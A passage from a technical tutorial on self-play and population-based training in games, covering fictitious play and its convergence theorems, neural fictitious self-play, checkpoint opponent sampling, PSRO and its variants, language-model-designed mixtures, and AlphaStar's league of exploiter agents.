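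Simulations of evolving populations also showed the predicted trend towards hierarchy. The proof assumes smooth payoffs. This is reasonable for agents that choose moves at random with gradually changing probabilities, but less so for deterministic agents, where changing one move can turn every win into a loss.

Neighboring checkpoints of a training run are usually similar, so a matrix of results between closely spaced checkpoints can look transitive even in a strongly cyclic game. Go seemed highly transitive until researchers trained agents that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs. The share of cycling therefore depends on both the game and the set of agents, and a low share among one run's checkpoints is weak evidence about how much cycling would appear with agents from outside that run.

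### Choosing a population size

None of this work gives a formula for how many agents to store. That number depends on the width of the top at the agent's current level, and measuring that width requires agents that training has not yet found.

In the chess study, Sanjaya and colleagues simulated fictitious play, which repeatedly trains a best response to the average of past play. They limited its memory to a fixed number of strategies. Training converged only when the memory was fairly large, and the minimum size depended on the amount of cycling. The simulations used the same payoff matrix of rating bands, so this minimum does not carry over to a neural network learning chess.

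It therefore makes sense to adjust the population size during training, starting with a moderate number of varied checkpoints and regularly testing the latest agent against all of them. If old checkpoints keep beating it, the population is probably too small or too uniform. More opponents help only if they add strategies the agent can't already beat, which the old versions in Big 2 mostly did not.

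A better starting point can also reduce the number of opponents needed. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, a suitable network design or imitation of skilled players places an agent higher up the spinning top, where fewer cycles remain. AlphaStar, for example, first learned from human games. One reviewer found this trade-off fascinating but wanted to see it tested, and another complained that the paper only hinted at practical advice. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its new perspective, but the meta-review called it borderline and criticized it for not demonstrating a use for its findings.

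## Training against past opponents by fictitious play

Plain self-play falls into cycles because each new agent only has to beat the latest one. The oldest remedy is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. George W. Brown proposed it in 1949 and published it in 1951. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), he meant it as an algorithm for computing equilibria of two-player zero-sum games.

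### The first rounds of rock-paper-scissors

If both players start with rock and break ties in the same way, they always make the same move and so have the same history. Suppose this history contains r rocks, p papers and s scissors. Each move's score is its wins minus its losses against the history, which is s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. Both players next choose the move with the highest score.

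| Round | Move | History (r, p, s) | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Plain self-play would switch to scissors in round 3. Fictitious play stays with paper, which beats the one rock in the history and draws with the one paper. After round 3, paper and scissors score equally against the history, and the tie is broken in favor of paper in the table.

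Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out how this continues. If ties always go to the move that comes first in the order rock, paper, scissors, play consists of one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers and so on. The moves never stop cycling, but each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before. After 900 rounds, the history contains 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors. The exploitability of the average strategy is then about 0.011, down from 0.11 after nine rounds. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

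In the cycle with uneven odds, 80 rounds of fictitious play starting from A produce A 30 times, B 16 times and C 34 times. These shares are already near the equilibrium of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, and their exploitability is below 0.02. Averaging a plain self-play run would work less well here because it visits the three options equally often. An even split has an exploitability of about 0.07, and a longer run would not reduce it.

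Fictitious play improves only the average strategy across iterations. The last iterate is still a pure strategy, so in rock-paper-scissors an opponent who knows it wins every game. Users therefore have to store or learn the average, which is especially burdensome when each policy is a large language model.

### What the theorems guarantee

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The exploitability of the players' average strategies goes to zero, regardless of their starting moves or how they break ties.

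However, the averages need not settle on a single strategy. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the second pays the first 1 if they match. The second player can also opt out and pay a fixed ¼. Any probability of heads between ¼ and ¾ is then an equilibrium strategy for the first player. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in games of this kind, a player who starts without a history never converges to any one of these equilibria, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Exploitability still goes to zero, so it is a better stopping criterion than whether the strategy has stopped changing.

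Fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium outside zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a version of rock-paper-scissors in which it never does from some starting moves. The winner gets 2 points, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing if they tie, so both players want to avoid ties. The players repeat each move in runs that grow in proportion to the whole history, so each new run moves the average of past play away from equilibrium again.

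Robinson's theorem also allows very slow convergence. As Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, explain, her proof removes one strategy at a time and implies that exploitability falls at least as fast as

t^(−1/(m + n − 2)),

up to a constant factor, for players with m and n strategies. With ten strategies each, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always at least as good as 1/√t, the rate in rock-paper-scissors, where halving takes only four times as many rounds.

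Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture, which allows any choice between tied moves. In their game, both players pick a number from 1 to n, and one pays the other if the numbers match. They slowed convergence to t^(−1/n) by breaking ties in the least helpful way. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in this game, so contrived tie-breaking might still have been the only cause of the slow convergence.

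Wang ruled this out with a ten-strategy game in which fictitious play has no ties after the first move and converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch and then moves to the next, and the links undo part of the progress each time.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first move. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. With 20 strategies per player, halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds, and with 76 it takes 256 times as many. So no single power of t is a guaranteed convergence rate for all games. It is not yet known which kinds of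 games guarantee Karlin's rate, or whether a game with n strategies can be as slow as t^(−1/n) without relying on ties.

These are worst cases constructed to converge slowly. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking, the results suggested Karlin's rate, so slow convergence on a particular game is possible but cannot be assumed. Daskalakis and Pan also note that follow the perturbed leader, a close relative of fictitious play that adds random noise to the scores, achieves the 1/√t rate.

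### From payoff matrices to poker

In poker, a pure strategy specifies an action for every combination of cards and bets that a player might see. The number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game, so the payoff matrix is too large to write down. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) instead store the probability of each action in each situation.

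Averaging these probabilities directly gives the wrong result. A past strategy should count in a situation only to the extent that its own earlier actions lead there. If past strategy i has weight wᵢ, reaches situation s with probability xᵢ(s) as far as its own actions are concerned, and then chooses action a with probability πᵢ(s, a), the average strategy chooses a with a probability proportional to

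the sum of wᵢ xᵢ(s) πᵢ(s, a) over all past strategies i.

For example, suppose one past strategy always raises and then always bluffs, while another raises 10% of the time and then never bluffs. If they have equal weight, the average strategy should bluff after 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, of its raises. Simply averaging the two bluffing rates would give 50%.

This version matches ordinary fictitious play exactly, but it has to visit every state of the game in every iteration. To avoid this, Heinrich and colleagues developed fictitious self-play, which learns from sampled games. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to its opponents' average strategy, and supervised learning to model its own average behavior.

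The approximation is acceptable because an earlier theorem shows that fictitious play still converges if the errors in the best responses shrink to zero. The learner also does not have to start from scratch in each iteration. If a new strategy enters the average with weight α, an exact best response to the old average is worse than the best response to the new average by at most α times the range of payoffs. After 1,000 iterations with equal weights, this loss is at most a thousandth of the range.

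### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each player two neural networks, one for the best response and one for the average policy. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each game, the agent picks the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average-policy network otherwise. It uses that network for the whole game.
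2. The agent stores all its experience in a memory of recent play. The best-response network learns from this memory which actions earn the most against the other players.
3. When the agent is using the best-response network, it also stores its own actions in a second memory. The average-policy network learns to imitate these actions.

The second memory keeps a random sample of everything added to it since training began, so the average-policy network imitates the whole history of best responses. The agent cannot use the average-policy network all the time, because then there would be no best-response behavior to imitate.

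Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. It reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what the exact version achieves after 1,000 iterations. Training diverged when they replaced the random sample with a sliding window of recent actions, and progress stalled when they raised the probability of using the best-response network to 0.5.

Heinrich and Silver also trained a standard deep Q-network, which always played its latest strategy apart from some random exploration. Its latest strategy remained highly exploitable, and the average of its past behavior did not approach an equilibrium either. They attribute this to the training data, which came from a narrow range of situations and changed abruptly with the strategy. Under neural fictitious self-play, opponents mostly use their slowly changing average policies, so the data change gradually.

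The evidence from Limit Texas Hold'em, a larger game, is weaker. The agent lost to the top three programs of a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750. This is a good result for an agent without built-in poker knowledge, but win rates against three programs do not measure exploitability. In these matches, the agent also always chose the average policy's most likely action, which removes the randomness that an equilibrium usually needs.

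Two networks and two memories are also more work to build and tune than a single policy. Policy gradient methods performed well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison when tuned, so they are a sensible baseline to try first.

### Sampling opponents from old checkpoints

To save computation, most projects train one network, save checkpoints and draw opponents from them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that recent work often samples past policies at random to approximate the opponents' average strategy, without keeping two memories. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), for example, draws a fixed opponent from a pool of checkpoints at the start of each episode. One parameter sets how strongly the draw favors the latest opponent. According to the paper, this follows the principle of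 fictitious play but does not implement it exactly.

Robinson's theorem does not cover this version, because the network takes small steps instead of finding a best response, and the project usually releases the latest network rather than the average. Drawing a random checkpoint before each game and using it throughout is a way to play an average that takes little compute, but the theorem does not guarantee that this average is close to an equilibrium.

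Playing against old opponents can still make training more stable. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies to race, wrestle and take penalty kicks. When two agents trained only against each other's latest versions, one gained an early lead and the other never caught up. Sampling random old versions of the opponent kept training balanced and produced more robust policies.

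OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). OpenAI included the past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", its term for the forgetting that lets plain self-play fall into cycles.

OpenAI did not choose past versions evenly. Every ten iterations, it added the current agent to the pool with a quality score equal to the highest score there. The chance of drawing opponent i was proportional to e^(qᵢ), where qᵢ is its score. If the current agent won, that opponent's score fell by

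0.01 / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past opponents and pᵢ is the probability of drawing opponent i. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each opponent appears, so an opponent's score falls, on average, in proportion to the agent's win rate against it. Opponents that are still hard to beat therefore gradually appear more often. AlphaStar's league instead used win rates directly to prioritize opponents. The scores also roughly track progress. When the agent improves quickly, old opponents soon become rare. A wide spread of ages among the sampled opponents means that much older versions are still hard to beat.

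One weakness of this rule is that scores never rise. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version with a low score, it will face that version more often only as the other scores fall. With 100 past opponents, closing a gap of one point takes at least 10,000 games against past versions, which is few for OpenAI Five but a lot for many projects.

### Choosing the share and age of old opponents

The 80/20 split is a reasonable starting point, but OpenAI's paper does not compare it with other splits. A simple calculation shows what the share does. Suppose a change in strategy improves the agent's score against its latest version by g but lowers its score against old opponents by l. If a share s of games is against old opponents, the change pays off when

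(1 − s) g > s l.

With 20% of its games against past opponents, the agent therefore gives up an old skill unless the loss against them is at least four times the gain against the current opponent. If it can learn to beat both, even a small share of games against past opponents rewards it for doing so. If the strategies conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors, the latest agent keeps cycling whatever the share. Even at 100%, the method is at best fictitious play, in which only the average strategy over time converges.

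An agent that trains against too few old opponents forgets how to beat earlier strategies, while training against too many wastes games, as in the card game Big 2. Sampling evenly from the whole history also delays the agent's response to new strategies. With 1,000 checkpoints, the newest appears in only 0.1% of games, which is a good reason to reserve a fixed share of games for the latest version.

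The age of the opponents matters as well as their number. Bansal and colleagues compared training against only the latest opponent with training against opponents from windows of different lengths, up to the full history. Using only the latest gave the worst results, but the best window differed between the four-legged and humanoid bodies. A window shorter than a full cycle drops a strategy before the cycle returns to it, which is consistent with the losses of the half-history agent in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison. That agent's win rates were also closer to 0% or 100% than the full-history agent's. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a smaller set of opponents.

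A practical approach is to start with about 20% old opponents and adjust the mix based on regular tests against the stored checkpoints. If the latest agent loses to some old versions, they should appear more often, and the sampling window must reach back far enough to include them. If it beats nearly all of them easily, a smaller share is enough. Neither adjustment helps with strategies that no earlier version played.

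## Growing a population with policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play weights past strategies by how often they were best responses, so it may have to find the same strategy hundreds of times before the average is right. Storing each strategy once and calculating how often to play it is more efficient. The double oracle algorithm, introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), does this. The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding sensors that an adversary has placed. The robot has too many possible paths to list in a payoff matrix, but a shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best one against any given mixture of sensor positions. A routine that returns a best response is called an oracle, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

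Each player starts with a list of one strategy. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only their listed strategies.
2. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture.
3. Add the best responses to the lists, or stop if both are already there.

If neither search finds anything new, neither player can gain by deviating, so the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the algorithm always stops. It can also stop early with a known error, because the payoffs of the two best responses bound the value of the game from above and below. In a symmetric game, the best response's score against the mixture is the mixture's exploitability.

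In the worst case, the algorithm has to add every strategy, but it often needs far fewer. On a map with 328 possible sensor placements, it finished in 47 iterations and about 8 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds.

### The PSRO loop

No shortest-path algorithm exists for StarCraft or poker. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used reinforcement learning as the oracle, and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In a symmetric game, the loop is:

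1. Play all agents in the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
2. Choose a mixture over the population.
3. Train a new agent, drawing its opponent from the mixture at the start of each game.
4. Add the new agent to the population, play it against the others to fill in its row of the matrix, and return to step 2.

The opponents do not learn while the new agent trains, so it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed target.

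Starting from rock alone and using the equilibrium as the mixture, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors after training two agents:

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | ½ | Paper |
| Rock, paper | All paper | ½ | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None wins |

Plain self-play takes the same steps up to scissors and then returns to rock. PSRO still has rock and paper in its population, and the equilibrium mix of all three cannot be exploited. Fictitious play was still slightly exploitable after 900 rounds. A round takes almost no computation in rock-paper-scissors, but in a large game each best response requires a full training run.

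PSRO outputs the mixture, which is played by drawing one agent at random before each game. The newest agent only has to beat the mixture on average, so it can lose to individual members. This may be why PSRO's later checkpoints lost to some earlier ones in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison.

### Which mixture to train against

Lanctot and colleagues show that the choice of mixture turns the loop into several older methods:

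- Training against only the latest agent is plain self-play.
- Training against all agents equally often is fictitious play.
- Training against the equilibrium is the double oracle algorithm.

The equilibrium often gives most of the population a probability of zero, so the new agent never meets those opponents or the situations they lead to. Lanctot and colleagues call this overfitting to the equilibrium. Their remedy, projected replicator dynamics, shifts probability towards agents that score above the mixture's average but keeps every agent's probability at or above a minimum.

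Later tests do not show that projected replicator dynamics, the remedy for overfitting, is generally better. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several versions of PSRO the same budget of 154 million training steps on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. They measured population exploitability, the exploitability of the best mixture that a population allows. It was about 0.19 when agents trained against the equilibrium, 0.23 with the uniform mixture and 0.37 with projected replicator dynamics. With only four runs per method, the gap between 0.19 and 0.23 is weak evidence of a real difference, but projected replicator dynamics clearly did worst.

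A population does help with another kind of overfitting, in which an agent adapts to the one opponent it trained with. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, then matched agents from separate runs. Their reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%.

### Training agents on their strengths

PSRO stalls once its population can form an equilibrium of the whole game, because no new agent beats the equilibrium mixture. That is enough for someone who only wants low exploitability, but Balduzzi and colleagues also want a population that can punish weak opponents. In the disc game, a cycle of three agents near the rim has the same equilibrium value as one near the center, but the rim cycle's version of paper wins by more against an opponent who only plays rock.

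The rectified Nash response trains several agents per round. Every agent with a positive probability in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the equilibrium agents that its predecessor beats or ties. The successor faces these opponents in proportion to their equilibrium probabilities.

Training agents on their weaknesses can backfire, as the disc game shows. Suppose three agents sit on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the first beats the second and loses to the third. If the first trains against the agent it beats, the gradient pushes it in the direction of 30 degrees, mostly outward. If it trains against the agent it loses to, the gradient pushes it in the direction of 150 degrees, mostly inward. Agents that work on their weaknesses therefore become more alike, and the cycle shrinks towards the center.

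The method aims to increase what Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

d(P) = the sum of pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0) over all pairs of agents i and j,

where p is the equilibrium mixture of the population and φ(i, j) is i's score against j. For rock-paper-scissors it is 1/6. For the cycle with uneven odds it is about 0.055, with each of the three matchups contributing the same amount. If one agent beats all others, it is zero. An agent that loses in an unusual way adds nothing, because it has no place in the equilibrium.

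The method risks filling the population with narrow specialists. If every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares, the method can keep adding agents that each exploit a single opponent.

### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games with strong cycles. In their version of Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among 3 areas, and the player who puts more coins on an area wins it. Whoever wins the most areas wins the game. There are only 66 ways to divide the coins. Differentiable Lotto is a continuous variant in which players place servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who divide themselves among the servers by distance. Small changes in position have small effects, so gradient ascent can act as the oracle.

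All methods had the same number of calls to the oracle, and their final populations were compared by relative population performance. Rectified Nash response beat the alternatives in both games across a wide range of budgets. Training against the equilibrium and training against the uniform mixture gave similar results, and self-play did worst.

That comparison used only the final agent from self-play. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent that self-play had produced, it still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed both the equilibrium and the uniform version of PSRO. A cycling agent passes through many different strategies, and with only 66 ways to divide the coins, its history may soon include most of the useful ones. Hernandez and colleagues got a similar result in their repeated rock-paper-scissors game. Storing the checkpoints of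 a plain self-play run is therefore a baseline worth trying before PSRO on a small, strongly cyclic game. Calculating how to mix the checkpoints still requires a payoff matrix.

### Where rectified Nash response fails

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-strategy game in which rectified Nash response never reaches the equilibrium. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the other three 70% of the time. The equilibrium is to always play this fourth strategy.

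Starting from rock, the method adds paper and scissors. The equilibrium plays each of the three a third of the time, so rock's successor trains against rock and scissors, the two strategies that rock does not lose to. Counting a draw as half a win, rock wins 75% of the time against an even mixture of these two, while the fourth strategy wins only 70%. The best response is therefore rock, which is already in the population. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method stops without finding the fourth strategy. Ordinary PSRO would train against an even mixture of all three. Rock, paper and scissors each win 50% against that mixture and the fourth strategy wins 70%, so ordinary PSRO would find the fourth strategy immediately.

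Rectified Nash response also rarely converged on randomly generated games, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who needs a strategy that is hard to exploit. This is consistent with the Blotto and Lotto results, because Balduzzi and colleagues compared populations with each other and did not measure exploitability. Training one additional agent per round against the full equilibrium mixture restores the double oracle guarantee if best responses are exact.

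Later variants reward diversity in other ways. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes methods that reward a new agent for behaving differently from the population or for producing different results against it. According to the survey, many of these measures have no clear connection to how well the population approximates an equilibrium. One exception, policy space diversity, rewards an agent for behaving in ways that no mixture of stored agents can reproduce. A population that can reproduce more behavior tends to allow a less exploitable mixture.

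Zhang and colleagues included this variant in their Goofspiel comparison, combined with four rules for choosing the mixture. At the smallest budget, 19 million steps, the diversity reward made all four worse. At 154 million steps it improved three of them, but with the equilibrium as the mixture, population exploitability was still slightly higher than without the reward. The diversity reward seems to help only late in training, if at all.

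### Exploitability that rises before it falls

Exploitability can rise during a PSRO run before it falls, so a run stopped early may end with a worse strategy than it started with. In the cycle with uneven odds, a run that starts at A adds C and then B. Its equilibrium mixture is first all A, then all C, and finally the equilibrium of the full game. Exploitability therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.3, then falls to zero.

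According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), there is no limit to how far exploitability may rise before convergence. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-strategy example in which exploitability, summed over both players, doubles from 2 to 4. Such increases matter in practice because large runs almost always end before they converge.

The problem is that the population's equilibrium is computed without considering opponents outside the population. Anytime PSRO instead searches for the mixture of stored agents that an unrestricted opponent can exploit least. With A and C in the population, that mixture plays A with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7, and its exploitability is about 0.043. The sequence of exploitabilities is then 0.1, 0.043, 0. In the example from McAleer and colleagues, exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3.

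To find this mixture, the method trains an opponent against the current mixture while shifting probability towards the stored agents that do well against that opponent. Exploitability never rises if the calculations are exact, but this isn't guaranteed with reinforcement learning, although exploitability mostly did not rise in experiments. *Self-Play PSRO* extends the method by training another agent against the same opponent and adding that agent's average behavior to the population too.

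Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection to the usual argument for anytime PSRO. Adding agents to a population can never make its least exploitable mixture worse, whatever the agents trained against, so a user can train with ordinary PSRO and search for that mixture only at the end. In the Goofspiel comparison, which scored all methods by the exploitability of this mixture, anytime PSRO was well ahead of ordinary PSRO after 38 million steps (0.22 against 0.41) but level with it after 154 million. Its faster early progress is still valuable when the training budget is small.

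### Approximate best responses

The double oracle proof assumes that the oracle finds a best response whenever one exists. As *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) notes, exact best responses are rarely practical to compute, so PSRO uses approximate ones. If training fails to produce an agent that beats the mixture, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or the training may have been too short or got stuck. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues uses the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a mixture that nobody could beat with the available resources. Its true exploitability may be much higher than the best score any trained agent achieved against it.

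PSRO converges in finite games even when some training runs fail, as long as each attempt has some chance of finding an improvement. It therefore makes sense to repeat a failed run with different random seeds before stopping.

Even with exact best responses, PSRO can need many agents in games with many decisions, because it draws one agent at the start and uses it for the whole game. Suppose an equilibrium needs a different bluffing rate for each of 100 hands. Two agents, one that always bluffs and one that never does, would be enough if a player could mix them separately for each hand. When the player must choose one agent in advance, matching 100 independent rates generally requires 101 deterministic agents.

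In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first but leveled off at a higher exploitability. They attribute the difference to neural fictitious self-play learning an average strategy for each situation. However, PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents. *XDO* (2021) fixes the high exploitability by mixing the stored agents at every decision. It reached low exploitability in far fewer iterations than PSRO, but each iteration requires solving a larger game, so the saving in total computation is smaller.

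### Reducing the cost

PSRO trains its agents one after another, often from scratch, so each has to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues addressed this by training a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against the levels below. The user has to guess the number of levels in advance, and the higher levels train against opponents that keep changing.

*Pipeline PSRO* avoids both problems by freezing agents from the bottom up. Only the lowest agent still in training faces a fixed set of opponents. When it stops improving, it joins the fixed population, and the next agent up, which has already been training, takes its place. A new agent then joins at the top. The method keeps PSRO's guarantee, and it beat all existing programs at Barrage Stratego, a shortened version of the board game Stratego. Other variants save computation by representing the whole population with one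 neural network, so new agents inherit the skills of earlier ones.

Filling in the payoff matrix usually takes the smaller share of the compute. A new agent only has to play the existing population, so in a symmetric game, adding a twenty-first agent takes 20 new pairings. Efficient PSRO, another variant in the survey, computes the mixture without the full matrix.

None of this limits how many agents PSRO may need. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff matrix alone, and for any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Such a rule uses no information about strategies outside the population, so one can construct a game where each best response is nearly useless. The limitation comes from the rule, because PSRO can solve some of the same games quickly with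 better-chosen opponents. If the equilibrium is a single strategy, three iterations can be enough even when N is 100.

Their own method, Global PSRO, chooses new agents by what they do for the population:

1. Train a batch of candidates, one against the usual mixture and the rest against random mixtures.
2. Estimate what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate.
3. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent that the estimate required.

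This also discourages narrow specialists, since an agent that exploits only one opponent does little to reduce population exploitability. After 154 million steps of Goofspiel, including the training needed for the estimates, Global PSRO reached 0.046, while the best alternative reached 0.132. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the advantage. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, ordinary PSRO did as well or slightly better, so the added steps are mainly worthwhile in larger games.

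### Letting a language model design the mixture

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of mixture with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. They started from the uniform mixture and scored each program by exploitability after 100 PSRO iterations on four small games.

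The resulting program combined several rules and changed their weights over time. When Li and colleagues removed its parts one by one, most of the complexity turned out to be unnecessary. They then wrote a simpler version by hand, projection matching, which works as follows:

1. Calculate each stored agent's score against the current mixture.
2. Subtract the plain average of these scores, and add the result to a running total for each agent.
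3. Give each agent with a positive total a probability proportional to it, and all others zero.
4. Repeat, with more repetitions for larger populations, and use the average of all the mixtures along the way.

Both versions ranked in the top three on all 18 evaluation games, which included the four training games, and had the lowest exploitability on 12. On games outside the training set, the simple version's exploitability was typically about 13% lower than the complicated one's.

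These results come from a single AlphaEvolve run, and the experiments used exact best responses on games small enough to search completely. Projection matching may therefore work less well with neural networks. It also uses only the payoff matrix, so the worst-case result of Zhang and colleagues applies to it.

### Best responses written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, uses a language model as the oracle. The model receives the rules of the game and the opponents' source code, or a summary of it, and writes a program meant to beat the current mixture. The program joins the population, and the loop continues for 20 iterations.

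Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of using the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote the program in one attempt, revised a losing program up to ten times, or searched for a better program with AlphaEvolve. They tested the results on two games:

- Rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, against 43 hand-written programs, mostly from past competitions.
- Leduc poker over 100 hands, against a near-equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can.

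The table gives the average score per match and the loss to the hardest opponent. For rock-paper-scissors, the one-attempt version received summaries and the revising version received code.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Leduc: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Revision | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
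| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Near-equilibrium player | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

More search reduced the worst loss in both games. In poker, the AlphaEvolve version also earned more on average than the near-equilibrium player, which does not adapt to weak opponents. Information about the opponents was essential. In rock-paper-scissors, a version without it averaged 135.3, similar to the one-attempt version, but its worst loss was 614.2.

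The neural network is a weak baseline. Its average of −108.9 is worse than random play, which breaks even on average against any opponent in rock-paper-scissors. A stronger baseline is an agent that uses a language model to predict the opponent's next move on every throw. With a 27-billion-parameter model, this agent averaged 193.2 with a worst loss of 67.2, but it needs 1,000 model calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

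The worst losses are also only lower bounds on exploitability, since nobody trained an opponent against the finished programs. For poker, the bound comes from three opponents. The model's training data probably included rock-paper-scissors programs, though Hennes and colleagues argue that the model still had to respond to a new mixture each time.

People can read a strategy written as code. The best poker program estimates its chance of winning the hand and the chance that the opponent will fold, then calculates whether a raise is profitable. Against a player who always calls, it stops bluffing, and a developer can check that rule in the code. It is unclear whether the method can handle games like StarCraft, where describing the state of play and the opponents takes far more text.

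## Running a league with exploiter agents

In PSRO, every new agent is trained to beat the current mixture. League training instead trains several kinds of agents together, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues developed it for AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). In StarCraft II, players pick one of three factions, gather resources and build an army, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Many strategies counter one another, and some take thousands of correct steps, so an agent is unlikely to discover those by chance.

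### Three kinds of agents

AlphaStar's league trained twelve neural networks at once. Each faction had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve started as copies of networks trained to imitate human players. The league periodically added a frozen copy of each network as a new player, which produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
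|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen copies, 15% past main exploiters and main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents, or their frozen copies while it is still weak | All frozen copies |
| Adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
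| Returns to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of its copies |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can use a strategy that would lose to any other opponent. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents have to train against that strategy. The exploiter then restarts from an agent trained on human games and looks for another weakness. At AlphaStar's speed of 50,000 steps per second, it has about 22 hours for each attempt. League exploiters instead look for strategies that beat every agent in the league.

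### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious play would draw opponents evenly from the league, but an agent learns little from opponents it always beats. Prioritized fictitious self-play draws them according to the agent's win rate. Agent A meets frozen opponent B with probability

f(P(A beats B)) / the sum of f(P(A beats C)) over all candidates C.

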